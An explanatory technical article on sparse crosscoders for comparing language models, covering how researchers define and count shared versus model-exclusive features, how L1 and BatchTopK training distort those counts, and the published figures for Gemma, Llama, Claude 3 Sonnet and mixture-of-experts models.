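# How many features sparse crosscoders find to be shared or model-specific

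## What a crosscoder measures and when a feature counts as exclusive

A sparse crosscoder is a small neural network that describes the internal states of two language models with one common dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, called a feature (or "latent" in some papers), has an activation strength that varies with the text and a fixed direction in each of the two models. Researchers usually train a crosscoder on a base model, which has only been pretrained on raw text, and the chat model that its developer fine-tuned from it to converse and follow instructions. They can then sort the features into those that both models use and those that only one uses. Published figures for the exclusive share range from well under 1% of the dictionary to several percent, and much of that variation comes from how researchers train the crosscoder and how they define an exclusive feature.

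### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer takes in that vector and adds its output to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a chosen layer is the activation that a crosscoder works on. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that these studies often use, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers.

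Individual neurons, the units inside a layer, have long looked like poor candidates for the basic parts of a model because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the research note from the AI company Anthropic that introduced the crosscoder, starts from the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap a little. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

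A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions from one model. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activation, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on one input.

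Researchers now disagree about whether models need this kind of untangling. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. A learned dictionary can still be valid, but it is one description of a model among several, and a count of its entries is specific to that description.

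Comparing a base model with its chat version is called model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to study than a whole model. Yet fine-tuning makes a model useful, and it also introduces faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Lindsey and colleagues compare model diffing to software review, where an engineer checks only what changed since the last version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, say it is appealing for safety work because an auditor does not have to know in advance which behaviour to test for.

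### One set of activations, two decoders

To train a crosscoder on a base model and a chat model, one feeds both models the same text and records the activation vector of each at the same layer and token. Call these $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. The encoder takes in both vectors and produces a single activation for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+e_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_i\right)$$

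Here the vectors $e_i$ are the feature's encoder weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then use the same activations $f_i(x)$ to rebuild the two vectors separately:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}$$

The vectors $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's directions in the two models, and the $c$ terms are further offsets. Since a feature has only one activation, it is on for both models or off for both. Any difference between the models must therefore be in the length or direction of the two vectors.

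The original loss, averaged over the training tokens, is

$$L=\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, with $\lambda$ setting its weight and $\|d\|$ standing for the length, or norm, of a direction. The norms belong in the penalty because otherwise the network could make every activation tiny and every direction correspondingly long, and so escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. Minder and colleagues, working on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features, tuned $\lambda$ to get an L0 of about 100, so that roughly one feature in 700 is active on a given token. (A later variant, the BatchTopK crosscoder, drops the penalty and simply keeps the strongest activations.)

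The penalty adds the two norms, which strongly affects how many features count as exclusive. An ordinary SAE trained on the joined activations would instead use the norm of the two directions joined end to end, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Suppose a feature has a chat norm of 1 and its base norm increases from 0 to 0.1. The sum rises from 1 to 1.1, or 10%, while the joint norm rises from 1 to about 1.005, or half a percent. Because the joint norm barely penalises a short base direction, a feature that helps reconstruct the base model's activations even slightly will keep one. Under the sum, the penalty grows in proportion to the base norm from the start, so the best base norm is zero unless the direction lowers reconstruction error by more than it raises the penalty.

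The two penalties also treat sharing differently. Under the sum, a shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2, the same as two exclusive features of norm 1 at the same activation. Under the joint norm, the shared feature's penalty is only 1.41, which favors sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) state in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that summing the norms encourages exclusive features, and that taking the norm over both models together does not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they note that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 for anyone who does not care about model-specific features.

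The dictionary's fixed number of places has the opposite effect, favoring shared features. A feature that serves both models reduces two reconstruction errors at once. It also incurs twice the penalty, but if a feature reduces error by more than the penalty it adds, doubling both doubles the net gain. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that when there are too few places, training will prefer shared features, and an exclusive feature has to activate often to get a place. The count of exclusive features therefore reflects both the sum of norms, which makes it easy for a feature to become exclusive once it has a place, and the competition for places, which makes it harder for a genuinely exclusive concept to get one.

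### Two scores and their cutoffs

Researchers decide whether a feature is exclusive after training, by comparing its two decoder norms. If the base norm is near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the base model's activations, and they call it chat-only. They set a numerical cutoff for "near zero" on one of two scales.

The relative norm, which comes from Anthropic's work, is one norm divided by the sum of both. With the chat norm on top,

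$$R=\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|+\|d^{\text{base}}\|}$$

A value of 1 means chat-only, 0 means base-only, and 0.5 means equal norms. Some papers reverse this scale. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts the base norm in the numerator, so 1 means base-only. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

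Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference, which divides by the larger norm instead of the sum:

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|)}+1\right)$$

This scale also runs from 0 through 0.5 to 1, so the two are easy to confuse. The classes are base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1.

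For a feature with the larger norm in the chat model, let $r$ be the base norm as a fraction of the chat norm. The relative norm is then $R=1/(1+r)$, and the relative norm difference is $\Delta=1-r/2$. If $\Delta=0.9$, then $r=0.2$, so the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction. The same feature has a relative norm of $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. For $R$ to reach 0.95, the base norm would have to fall to about 5% of the chat norm.

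| Base norm as a share of chat norm | Relative norm | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A feature whose base norm is a tenth of its chat norm is therefore chat-only by the cutoffs of Minder and colleagues but not exclusive by those of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Real dictionaries contain many such features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two models from different developers, and selected the 500 features that leaned most towards each. The mean relative norm, with Llama's norm in the numerator, was 0.89 for the Llama group and 0.17 for the Qwen group. A feature at either mean would fail the 0.95/0.05 test but pass the cutoffs of Minder and colleagues, because the two values convert to relative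 norm differences of 0.94 and just under 0.10. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that a norm of exactly zero practically never occurs in a standard crosscoder, so there is no natural cutoff.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) used looser cutoffs to compare two small models of different design. It set the exclusive cutoffs on the relative norm difference at 0.3 and 0.7, so a feature can count as exclusive even when its weaker direction is 60% as long as its stronger one. The choice of cutoff matters less when features form separate clusters. When Lindsey and colleagues plotted relative norms for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the features fell into three such clusters, and a cutoff anywhere in the gaps would have given much the same count. Chaudhari and colleagues saw no clear clusters, so changing their cutoffs would change the count.

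The norms also depend on the scale of the activations, so a model with longer activation vectors overall gets longer decoder directions. The public code in *crosscoder model diff replication*, an open reproduction of the Claude experiment on Gemma 2 2B, rescales each model's activations to the same average norm before training. Minder and colleagues report that the chat model's larger activations shift their whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat end. This shift can push a feature near 0.9 past the cutoff for counting as exclusive, but it doesn't change how a feature near 0.5 is classified.

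### What "shared" leaves open

Two directions of equal length can still point different ways. To check, researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $d^{\text{base}}\cdot d^{\text{chat}}$ divided by the product of their norms, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Lindsey and colleagues found nearly all shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet closely aligned, but a few thousand had low or even negative similarity. They suspect that in those cases the fine-tuned model puts an old concept to a new use. Such a feature marks a real difference between the models, and a count based on norms files it under "shared". For unrelated models the problem is worse: in their first, standard crosscoder, Chaudhari and colleagues found many features with matching norms and a cosine similarity near zero. (For exclusive features the cosine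 means little, since one of the two directions has almost no length.)

Even when a feature's decoder norms are equal, the encoder may compute its activation mostly from one model. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model, reports that decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average effectively determined whether a feature fired. The same mismatch could occur in a two-model crosscoder, which has the same architecture.

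### What the fraction divides by

The exclusive share is usually the number of exclusive features divided by the size of the dictionary, which the researcher picks before training. The dictionary had 16,384 features in the open reproduction, 73,728 for Minder and colleagues and a million for Lindsey and colleagues. Some of these features are dead, meaning they never or hardly ever activate, including 8.1% of those in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. Others lie between the cutoffs and belong to no class. In that same crosscoder, the base-only, chat-only and shared classes together hold 58,182 features, and the remaining 21% of the dictionary is dead or unclassified. Dividing by the number of classified features instead of the size of the dictionary would raise the exclusive share by about a quarter.

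The fraction of features that are exclusive does not measure how much of a model's concepts, computation or behaviour is new. A concept may take up one feature or several, depending on the size of the dictionary. Each feature counts once however often it is active, although Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The count covers only the layer on which the crosscoder was trained, and the crosscoder does not fully reconstruct that layer's activations. The L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues accounts for 84% of the variance in the two models' activations, and the part it fails to reconstruct still carries a good deal of information about the chat model's behaviour.

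## Counts from decoder norms in trained crosscoders

Few researchers have published how many features fall into each class. Lindsey and colleagues published the first count, which also used the largest dictionary. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, and of its base model. They found between 4,000 and 5,000 features exclusive to each model, which is 0.4–0.5% of the dictionary for each and at most about 1% in total.

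Lindsey and colleagues give no numerical cutoff, but this matters less here because the three clusters were well separated. They describe a few striking exclusive features, including base-only features for conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid, but they say they cherry-picked these. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features, although they often found clear ones by checking which were active on a token of interest. The count includes the uninterpreted features, which may reflect real changes from fine-tuning or may be by-products of how the crosscoder was trained. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting.

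The few thousand shared features whose directions disagree between the two models are about as numerous as the features exclusive to either model. If these shared features are old concepts put to new uses, as Lindsey and colleagues suspect, the 1% exclusive share omits much of what fine-tuning changed.

### One crosscoder, two counts

The open reproduction on Gemma 2 2B repeated the experiment with a much smaller dictionary of 16,384 features. Its developers trained the crosscoder on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from real conversations between people and chatbots. On average, 81 features were active on each token, and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. The features again fell mostly into three groups. The developers reported about 225 chat-only features (1.4% of the dictionary) and about 60 base-only features (0.4%), but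 did not state a cutoff.

Minder and colleagues later recounted the features in the same crosscoder with their own cutoffs, 0.1 and 0.9 on the relative norm difference. They got 265 chat-only features (1.6%), 98 base-only (0.6%) and 14,652 shared (89.4%), with 1,369 (8.4%) in none of these classes. Both counts use the same trained crosscoder, so the difference comes from how the two groups sorted the features. The chat-only count rose by about 18% and the base-only count by about 63%. These shifts are small as percentages of the whole dictionary, but the ratio of chat-only to base-only features fell from nearly four to one to under three to one.

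The 1,369 unclassified features could change the result much more. They outnumber the exclusive features by nearly four to one, and all of them lie between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. Setting the exclusive cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.6 would make all of them exclusive and raise the exclusive share of this crosscoder's features from 2.2% to 10.6%.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses cutoffs about that loose. The team took three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained each further with six different methods on a dataset of AI-rated answers. They trained a crosscoder on each of the 18 before-and-after pairs and set its cutoffs by a statistical fit to the relative norms. The cutoff for features exclusive to the original model was 0.4 in every pair. The cutoff for features exclusive to the further-trained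 model was 0.5, the point of equal norms, in 17 of the 18. In those 17 pairs, a feature whose direction is 1% longer after the extra training counts as exclusive to the further-trained model, even though it has only strengthened slightly. About 95% of the features in these crosscoders were also dead by the end of training. The paper charts the share of each class but doesn't state the counts, and the shares wouldn't be comparable with the others anyway because it uses "exclusive" so differently.

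### The missing chat template

Minder and colleagues also trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models. It has 3,176 chat-only features, or 4.3% of its dictionary, compared with 1.6% in the open reproduction. Its dictionary is four and a half times as large, but a proportional increase in every type of feature would have raised the number of chat-only features without changing their share.

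The open reproduction may have missed some chat-specific features because it did not use Gemma's official chat template, the set of special tokens that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Its developers found that the template often broke the base model, so they labelled the speakers in plain words instead. A crosscoder cannot learn features specific to tokens it never receives. The developers suspected at the time that some chat-specific features fire mainly on template tokens, and later evidence supports this. In a BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the template, 40% of the chat-only features fire mostly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there.

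Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could together explain the low count in the open reproduction. This is plausible, but nobody varied the template alone. The two crosscoders also differ in their general text, amount of training (400 million tokens versus 200 million) and sparsity, so the template's share of the gap is unknown.

Including the template also has a drawback. A base model has seen these tokens rarely or never in training, so a difference between the models at those positions may partly reflect how poorly the base model handles unfamiliar tokens. Because of this problem, Minder and colleagues changed the template when they moved to Llama 3, whose base and chat models have very different embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) for some of the special tokens. They replaced several of these tokens with ordinary line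 breaks and hash signs. With the changed template, their L1 crosscoders found 1,844 chat-only features for Llama 3.2 1B and 2,442 for Llama 3.1 8B. Any count of chat-only features depends on the text that the researchers fed to both models.

Chat-only features outnumber base-only ones in Gemma, whereas the two numbers were about equal in Claude 3 Sonnet and in the 2025 update by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. The template is not needed to explain this imbalance, which also appeared in the open reproduction, where no template was used. The reproduction's developers could not tell whether the imbalance was a property of Gemma 2 2B or an artefact of their training. Minder and colleagues also found more chat-only features, using different text and a larger dictionary, so a quirk of one training run now looks unlikely. The imbalance could still be specific to this pair of models.

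### Two models trained separately

A chat model inherits its weights from its base model, so one would expect a crosscoder to find many features shared between them. Chaudhari and colleagues instead trained two five-layer models from scratch, so neither inherited weights from the other. Both models trained on the same set of about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple English stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Both used the same number of parameters per token.

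Of the 23,076 features counted in the crosscoder for the third layer, 910 (3.9%) were exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 (14.0%) were exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 (82.1%) were shared. The exclusive share is far higher than in any of the base–chat comparisons, but an unknown part of it is due to the loose cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, which leave no unclassified band next to the shared class. Chaudhari and colleagues take the imbalance between the two exclusive counts as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer and more specialised features. That may be right, though longer activation vectors in the dense model would also shift the counts in its favour.

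The shared count needs at least as much care. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates sharing when two models differ a lot, because so many features in their first one had similar norms but unrelated directions. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary for features that must be shared, each with a single direction for both models and a lighter sparsity penalty. The published counts come from this version, combined with BatchTopK.

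The reserved features point the same way in both models by design. Among the other features in the shared range, some pairs of directions still had low cosine similarity, and some were almost exactly opposite. The 82.1% therefore includes both features that the researchers designated as shared and features that may not be, and Chaudhari and colleagues do not say how many there are of each.

Still, a low cosine similarity is weaker evidence here than it is for a base model and its chat version. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a concept will probably keep its direction. Two models trained from scratch have no common set of axes and could easily store the same concept along unrelated directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken simulate this in a synthetic test of crosscoders for different architectures, where they give the second model a randomly transformed copy of each concept's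 direction in the first. A feature that fires on the same text and helps reconstruct both models may be truly shared even if its cosine similarity is zero. The standard crosscoder may well have inflated the shared count, but the cosine similarities alone are not enough to show that it did.

In Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder for two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, 5% of the features are model-exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved this share of the dictionary for exclusive features before training, so the 5% figure is not an estimate of how much the two models differ.

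### Why the counts show no trend with model size

The table collects the counts from the comparisons above. The cutoffs are all on the relative norm difference.

| Models (first / second) | Dictionary size | Training loss | Cutoffs | Only in first | Only in second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, base / chat | 1 million | L1 | not given | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | not given |
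| Gemma 2 2B, base / chat, first count | 16,384 | L1 | not given | about 60 (0.4%) | about 225 (1.4%) | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B, base / chat, recount | 16,384 | L1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 98 (0.6%) | 265 (1.6%) | 14,652 (89.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base / chat | not given | L1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | not given | 1,844 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base / chat | not given | L1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | not given | 2,442 | not given |
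| Mixture-of-experts / dense, five layers each | 23,076 counted | BatchTopK with reserved shared features | 0.3 and 0.7 | 910 (3.9%) | 3,226 (14.0%) | 18,940 (82.1%) |

The exclusive share is about 1% for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% for Gemma 2 2B and about 18% for the two five-layer models, but the comparisons differ in too many other ways to show that larger models have smaller exclusive shares. The five-layer models are not a base model and its fine-tuned version, and their crosscoder had a different loss and much looser cutoffs. The Sonnet and Gemma dictionaries differ in size by a factor of 60. Their training text probably differs as well, since the Gemma reproduction was made without knowledge of what Anthropic had used.

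Gemma 2 2B's chat-only share is 1.6% in the open reproduction, 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues and 0.2% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. These shares differ more than twentyfold even though they come from the same layer of the same two models and use the same cutoffs. Sonnet's 0.4–0.5% lies within that range, and any effect of model size would have to be very large to stand out against such a spread.

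There is also no simple way to correct for dictionary size. If fine-tuning added a fixed number of concepts and each took up one feature, a larger dictionary would have a smaller exclusive share, because the extra features would go to shared concepts. But a larger dictionary also has room for rarer exclusive concepts that a smaller one leaves out, and it may split one concept into several features. These effects can move the exclusive share in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their net effect on exclusive features in these models.

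The two Llama models come closest to a fair comparison, since the same group trained both crosscoders with the same kind of loss. The larger model has about a third more chat-only features, but its crosscoder was also far less sparse, with an L0 of 201 against 110. Without the dictionary sizes, it is unclear whether the share of features that are chat-only went up or down. Llama 3.1 8B's activation vectors are twice as long as Llama 3.2 1B's, so if Minder and colleagues kept the ratio they used for Gemma, 32 features per vector entry, the larger model's dictionary was twice the size and its chat-only share was about a third lower. If the dictionaries were the same size, its share was about a third higher.

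## Why the L1 loss inflates the exclusive count and what BatchTopK changes

A chat-only feature has almost no base norm, but the base model may still contain the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways L1 training produces chat-only features for concepts that both models have. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty pushes a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model weakly represents the concept. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one or more separate features for each model.

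### How a weak concept disappears

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, no other feature overlaps with it, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.6. If the true strength in a model is $s$ and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $c$, that model contributes

$$(s-c)^2+0.6\,c$$

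to the loss. The minimum is at $c=s-0.3$, or at zero if $s$ is 0.3 or less. The crosscoder therefore keeps 0.7 of the concept in the chat model and none of it in the base model. Rebuilding even 0.1 of it in the base model would lower the squared error from 0.09 to 0.04, a gain of 0.05, but would add 0.06 to the penalty.

The penalty subtracts 0.3 from both strengths, which removes less than a third of the concept's strength in the chat model and all of it in the base model. The feature's relative norm difference becomes 1, the score of a concept that the base model lacks. The true strengths would have given 0.85, which is below the chat-only cutoff of 0.9.

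Every concept with a base strength of 0.3 or less would get a score of 1. Shrinkage therefore moves features from the range between "shared" and "chat-only" into the chat-only group, so the chat-only count can be too high even if changing the cutoff barely affects it. Shrinkage may also partly explain the gaps between the three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet, since Lindsey and colleagues used the same penalty.

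### How one concept becomes two features

Latent Decoupling can happen because the L1 penalty and the reconstruction both stay the same when a shared feature is split into a base-only and a chat-only feature with the same two directions and the same activation.

If the two models always use the concept on the same text, the shared feature still has an advantage, because it takes up one place in the dictionary and the pair takes up two. That advantage reverses when the models use the concept in partly different contexts. Suppose both models use it on some tokens, only the chat model on others, and only the base model on yet others. An accurate description needs three features: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. But two features can produce the same reconstruction if the chat-only one is active wherever the chat model uses the concept and the base-only one is active wherever the base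 model does. The L1 penalty is again equal, so the two-feature version saves a place without increasing the loss, and the dictionary then has no shared feature for a concept the models share.

Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B by comparing the chat direction of every chat-only feature with the base direction of every base-only feature. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they took the tokens on which at least one feature was strongly active (above 70% of the pair's maximum) and measured how often the other was weakly active (below 30%). In 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. Others overlapped substantially, as expected from decoupling.

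The pairs that never fire together are harder to call errors. Both models encode the concept in nearly the same direction but use it on different text, so fine-tuning changed where the concept is used, even though it did not add a new one. The 109 pairs account for at most 3.4% of the chat-only features. Decoupling could be more common than that, because the base model's version of a concept may be spread over several features, none of which closely matches the chat-only one.

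### Latent Scaling

To test each chat-only feature directly, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes the feature's activations and its chat direction and finds the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits them to some target vectors $y(x)$ by least squares. The best multiplier has a closed form:

$$\beta_j=\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot y(x)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

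A multiplier near zero means the target contains almost none of the feature. The test computes $\beta$ for the base model and the chat model and divides the base value by the chat value. It does this for two kinds of target because each of the two artefacts shows up in a different one.

The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}=\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}/\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}$, detects Complete Shrinkage. Its target is the part of each model's activations that remains after subtracting every feature except the one being tested. In the example above, 0.3 of the concept remains in the base model and 1 in the chat model, while the feature itself has a strength of 0.7. The ratio is

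$$\nu^{\varepsilon}=\frac{0.3/0.7}{1/0.7}=0.3$$

which recovers the true relative strength that the decoder norms had lost. A feature passes if its error ratio is below 0.2, so this one fails. (The limit corresponds to the norm cutoff of 0.9.)

The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}=\beta^{r,\text{base}}/\beta^{r,\text{chat}}$, detects Latent Decoupling. It compares how strongly the feature is present in the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations. If a base-only twin reconstructs the same concept on the same tokens, the feature is equally strong in both reconstructions, and the ratio is close to 1. The error ratio would miss this case because the twin leaves little of the concept in the base model's error. The reconstruction ratio would miss the shrinkage example because nothing in the base reconstruction corresponds to the concept. Features that overlap with the tested one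 can also raise the reconstruction ratio, so even a chat-specific feature usually has a value above zero. The limit for this ratio is looser, at 0.5.

Minder and colleagues computed both ratios on 50 million tokens. In the L1 crosscoder, 18% of the chat-only features had a reconstruction ratio within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared features. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and most chat-only features failed at least one of the two tests. With a more lenient limit of 0.6, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only features (67.1%) still counted as false.

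The same audit of the open reproduction's crosscoder gave similar results. Of its 265 chat-only features, 17.7% fell within the same middle range of shared features, though some were clearly distinct from the shared features. The error ratios were even higher. The problem therefore comes from the L1 loss rather than from one team's training run.

### Limiting the number of active features

A BatchTopK crosscoder has the same encoder and decoders but no L1 penalty. For every token and feature in a training batch, it computes the score

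$$v_i(x)=f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

In a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the activations with the $n\cdot k$ highest scores and sets all others to zero. With $k=100$, a token has 100 active features on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer.

BatchTopK removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, since a longer base direction no longer adds to the loss. If the feature in the example is among those kept, the best reconstruction has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, which gives the correct score of 0.85. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because where both models use a concept, a pair of exclusive features takes up two of the active places instead of the one that a shared feature needs. The three-feature description now has the advantage on those tokens, provided the dictionary has room for it.

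Minder and colleagues trained both their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with the same dictionary size and the same text, half from the web and half from chat conversations. They matched the sparsity closely, with an L0 of 101 for L1 and 99.5 for BatchTopK.

| Class (relative norm difference) | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only (0–0.1) | 1,437 (1.9%) | 5 (under 0.01%) |
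| Chat-only (0.9–1) | 3,176 (4.3%) | 134 (0.18%) |
| Shared (0.4–0.6) | 53,569 (72.7%) | 62,373 (84.6%) |
| Dead or unclassified | 15,546 (21.1%) | 11,216 (15.2%) |

The L1 crosscoder had about 24 times as many chat-only features as the BatchTopK crosscoder and nearly 300 times as many base-only features. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed the activations better, explaining about 88% of the variance against 84%, so its lower counts do not result from a poorer fit. Its 134 chat-only features had error ratios of almost zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared features. Only one counted as a false chat-only feature at the 0.6 limit. None had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any feature whose relative norm difference was below 0.6.

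There is less evidence about base-only features. The Latent Scaling audit tested chat-only features, so it does not show how many of the 1,437 base-only features were artefacts. The drop to 5 with BatchTopK could mean that nearly all of them were artefacts, or that BatchTopK misses concepts the chat model has lost.

### Fewer chat-only features but more chat-specific ones

Minder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BatchTopK finds more chat-specific features than L1 does. This seems to contradict the table, but the conclusion rests on a different comparison. They took the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm differences, whether or not these reached 0.9. They then counted how many in each group had both ratios below a common limit, and BatchTopK was ahead at every limit they tried. A later table gives these counts:

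| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

Since only 134 BatchTopK features are chat-only, at least 167 of the 301 in the first row have a relative norm difference below 0.9. According to Latent Scaling, these features are largely absent from the base model, but their base directions are too long to meet the norm cutoff. The L1 penalty would tend to shrink those directions to zero. A fixed norm cutoff therefore counts too many features as chat-only under L1 and leaves out many relevant ones under BatchTopK.

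The last BatchTopK figure, 3,269, is larger than the group of 3,176 it should come from, so the table must include some features from outside that group. The gap at the strictest limit, 13 against 301, is probably too wide for this alone to explain.

The answer is also less clear if "chat-specific" features must pass the norm cutoff as well as both Latent Scaling tests. BatchTopK can then have at most 134 such features. Based on the counts in the table, L1 has between 13 and 982 that pass at the actual limits of 0.2 and 0.5 (0.4% to 31% of its chat-only features). The L1 crosscoder could therefore contain more features that pass all three tests than BatchTopK does, among a much larger number that do not.

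BatchTopK's clearer advantage is that its norms indicate how chat-specific a feature is. Across the features compared, the relative norm difference correlated with the error ratio at 0.87 and with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73. Researchers can rank BatchTopK features by this difference and expect the top ones to be the most chat-specific, but they need Latent Scaling to sort L1 features. Minder and colleagues' intervention experiments support the same distinction.

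### Llama and narrower fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two pairs in which the earlier model could already hold a conversation. One pair was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and Meditron3, which other developers fine-tuned from it on medical text. The other was a small reasoning model based on Qwen and a version that Nvidia trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. In the table, a feature counts as exclusive if the 0.9 cutoff assigns it only to the later model, and an exclusive feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

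| Later model | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

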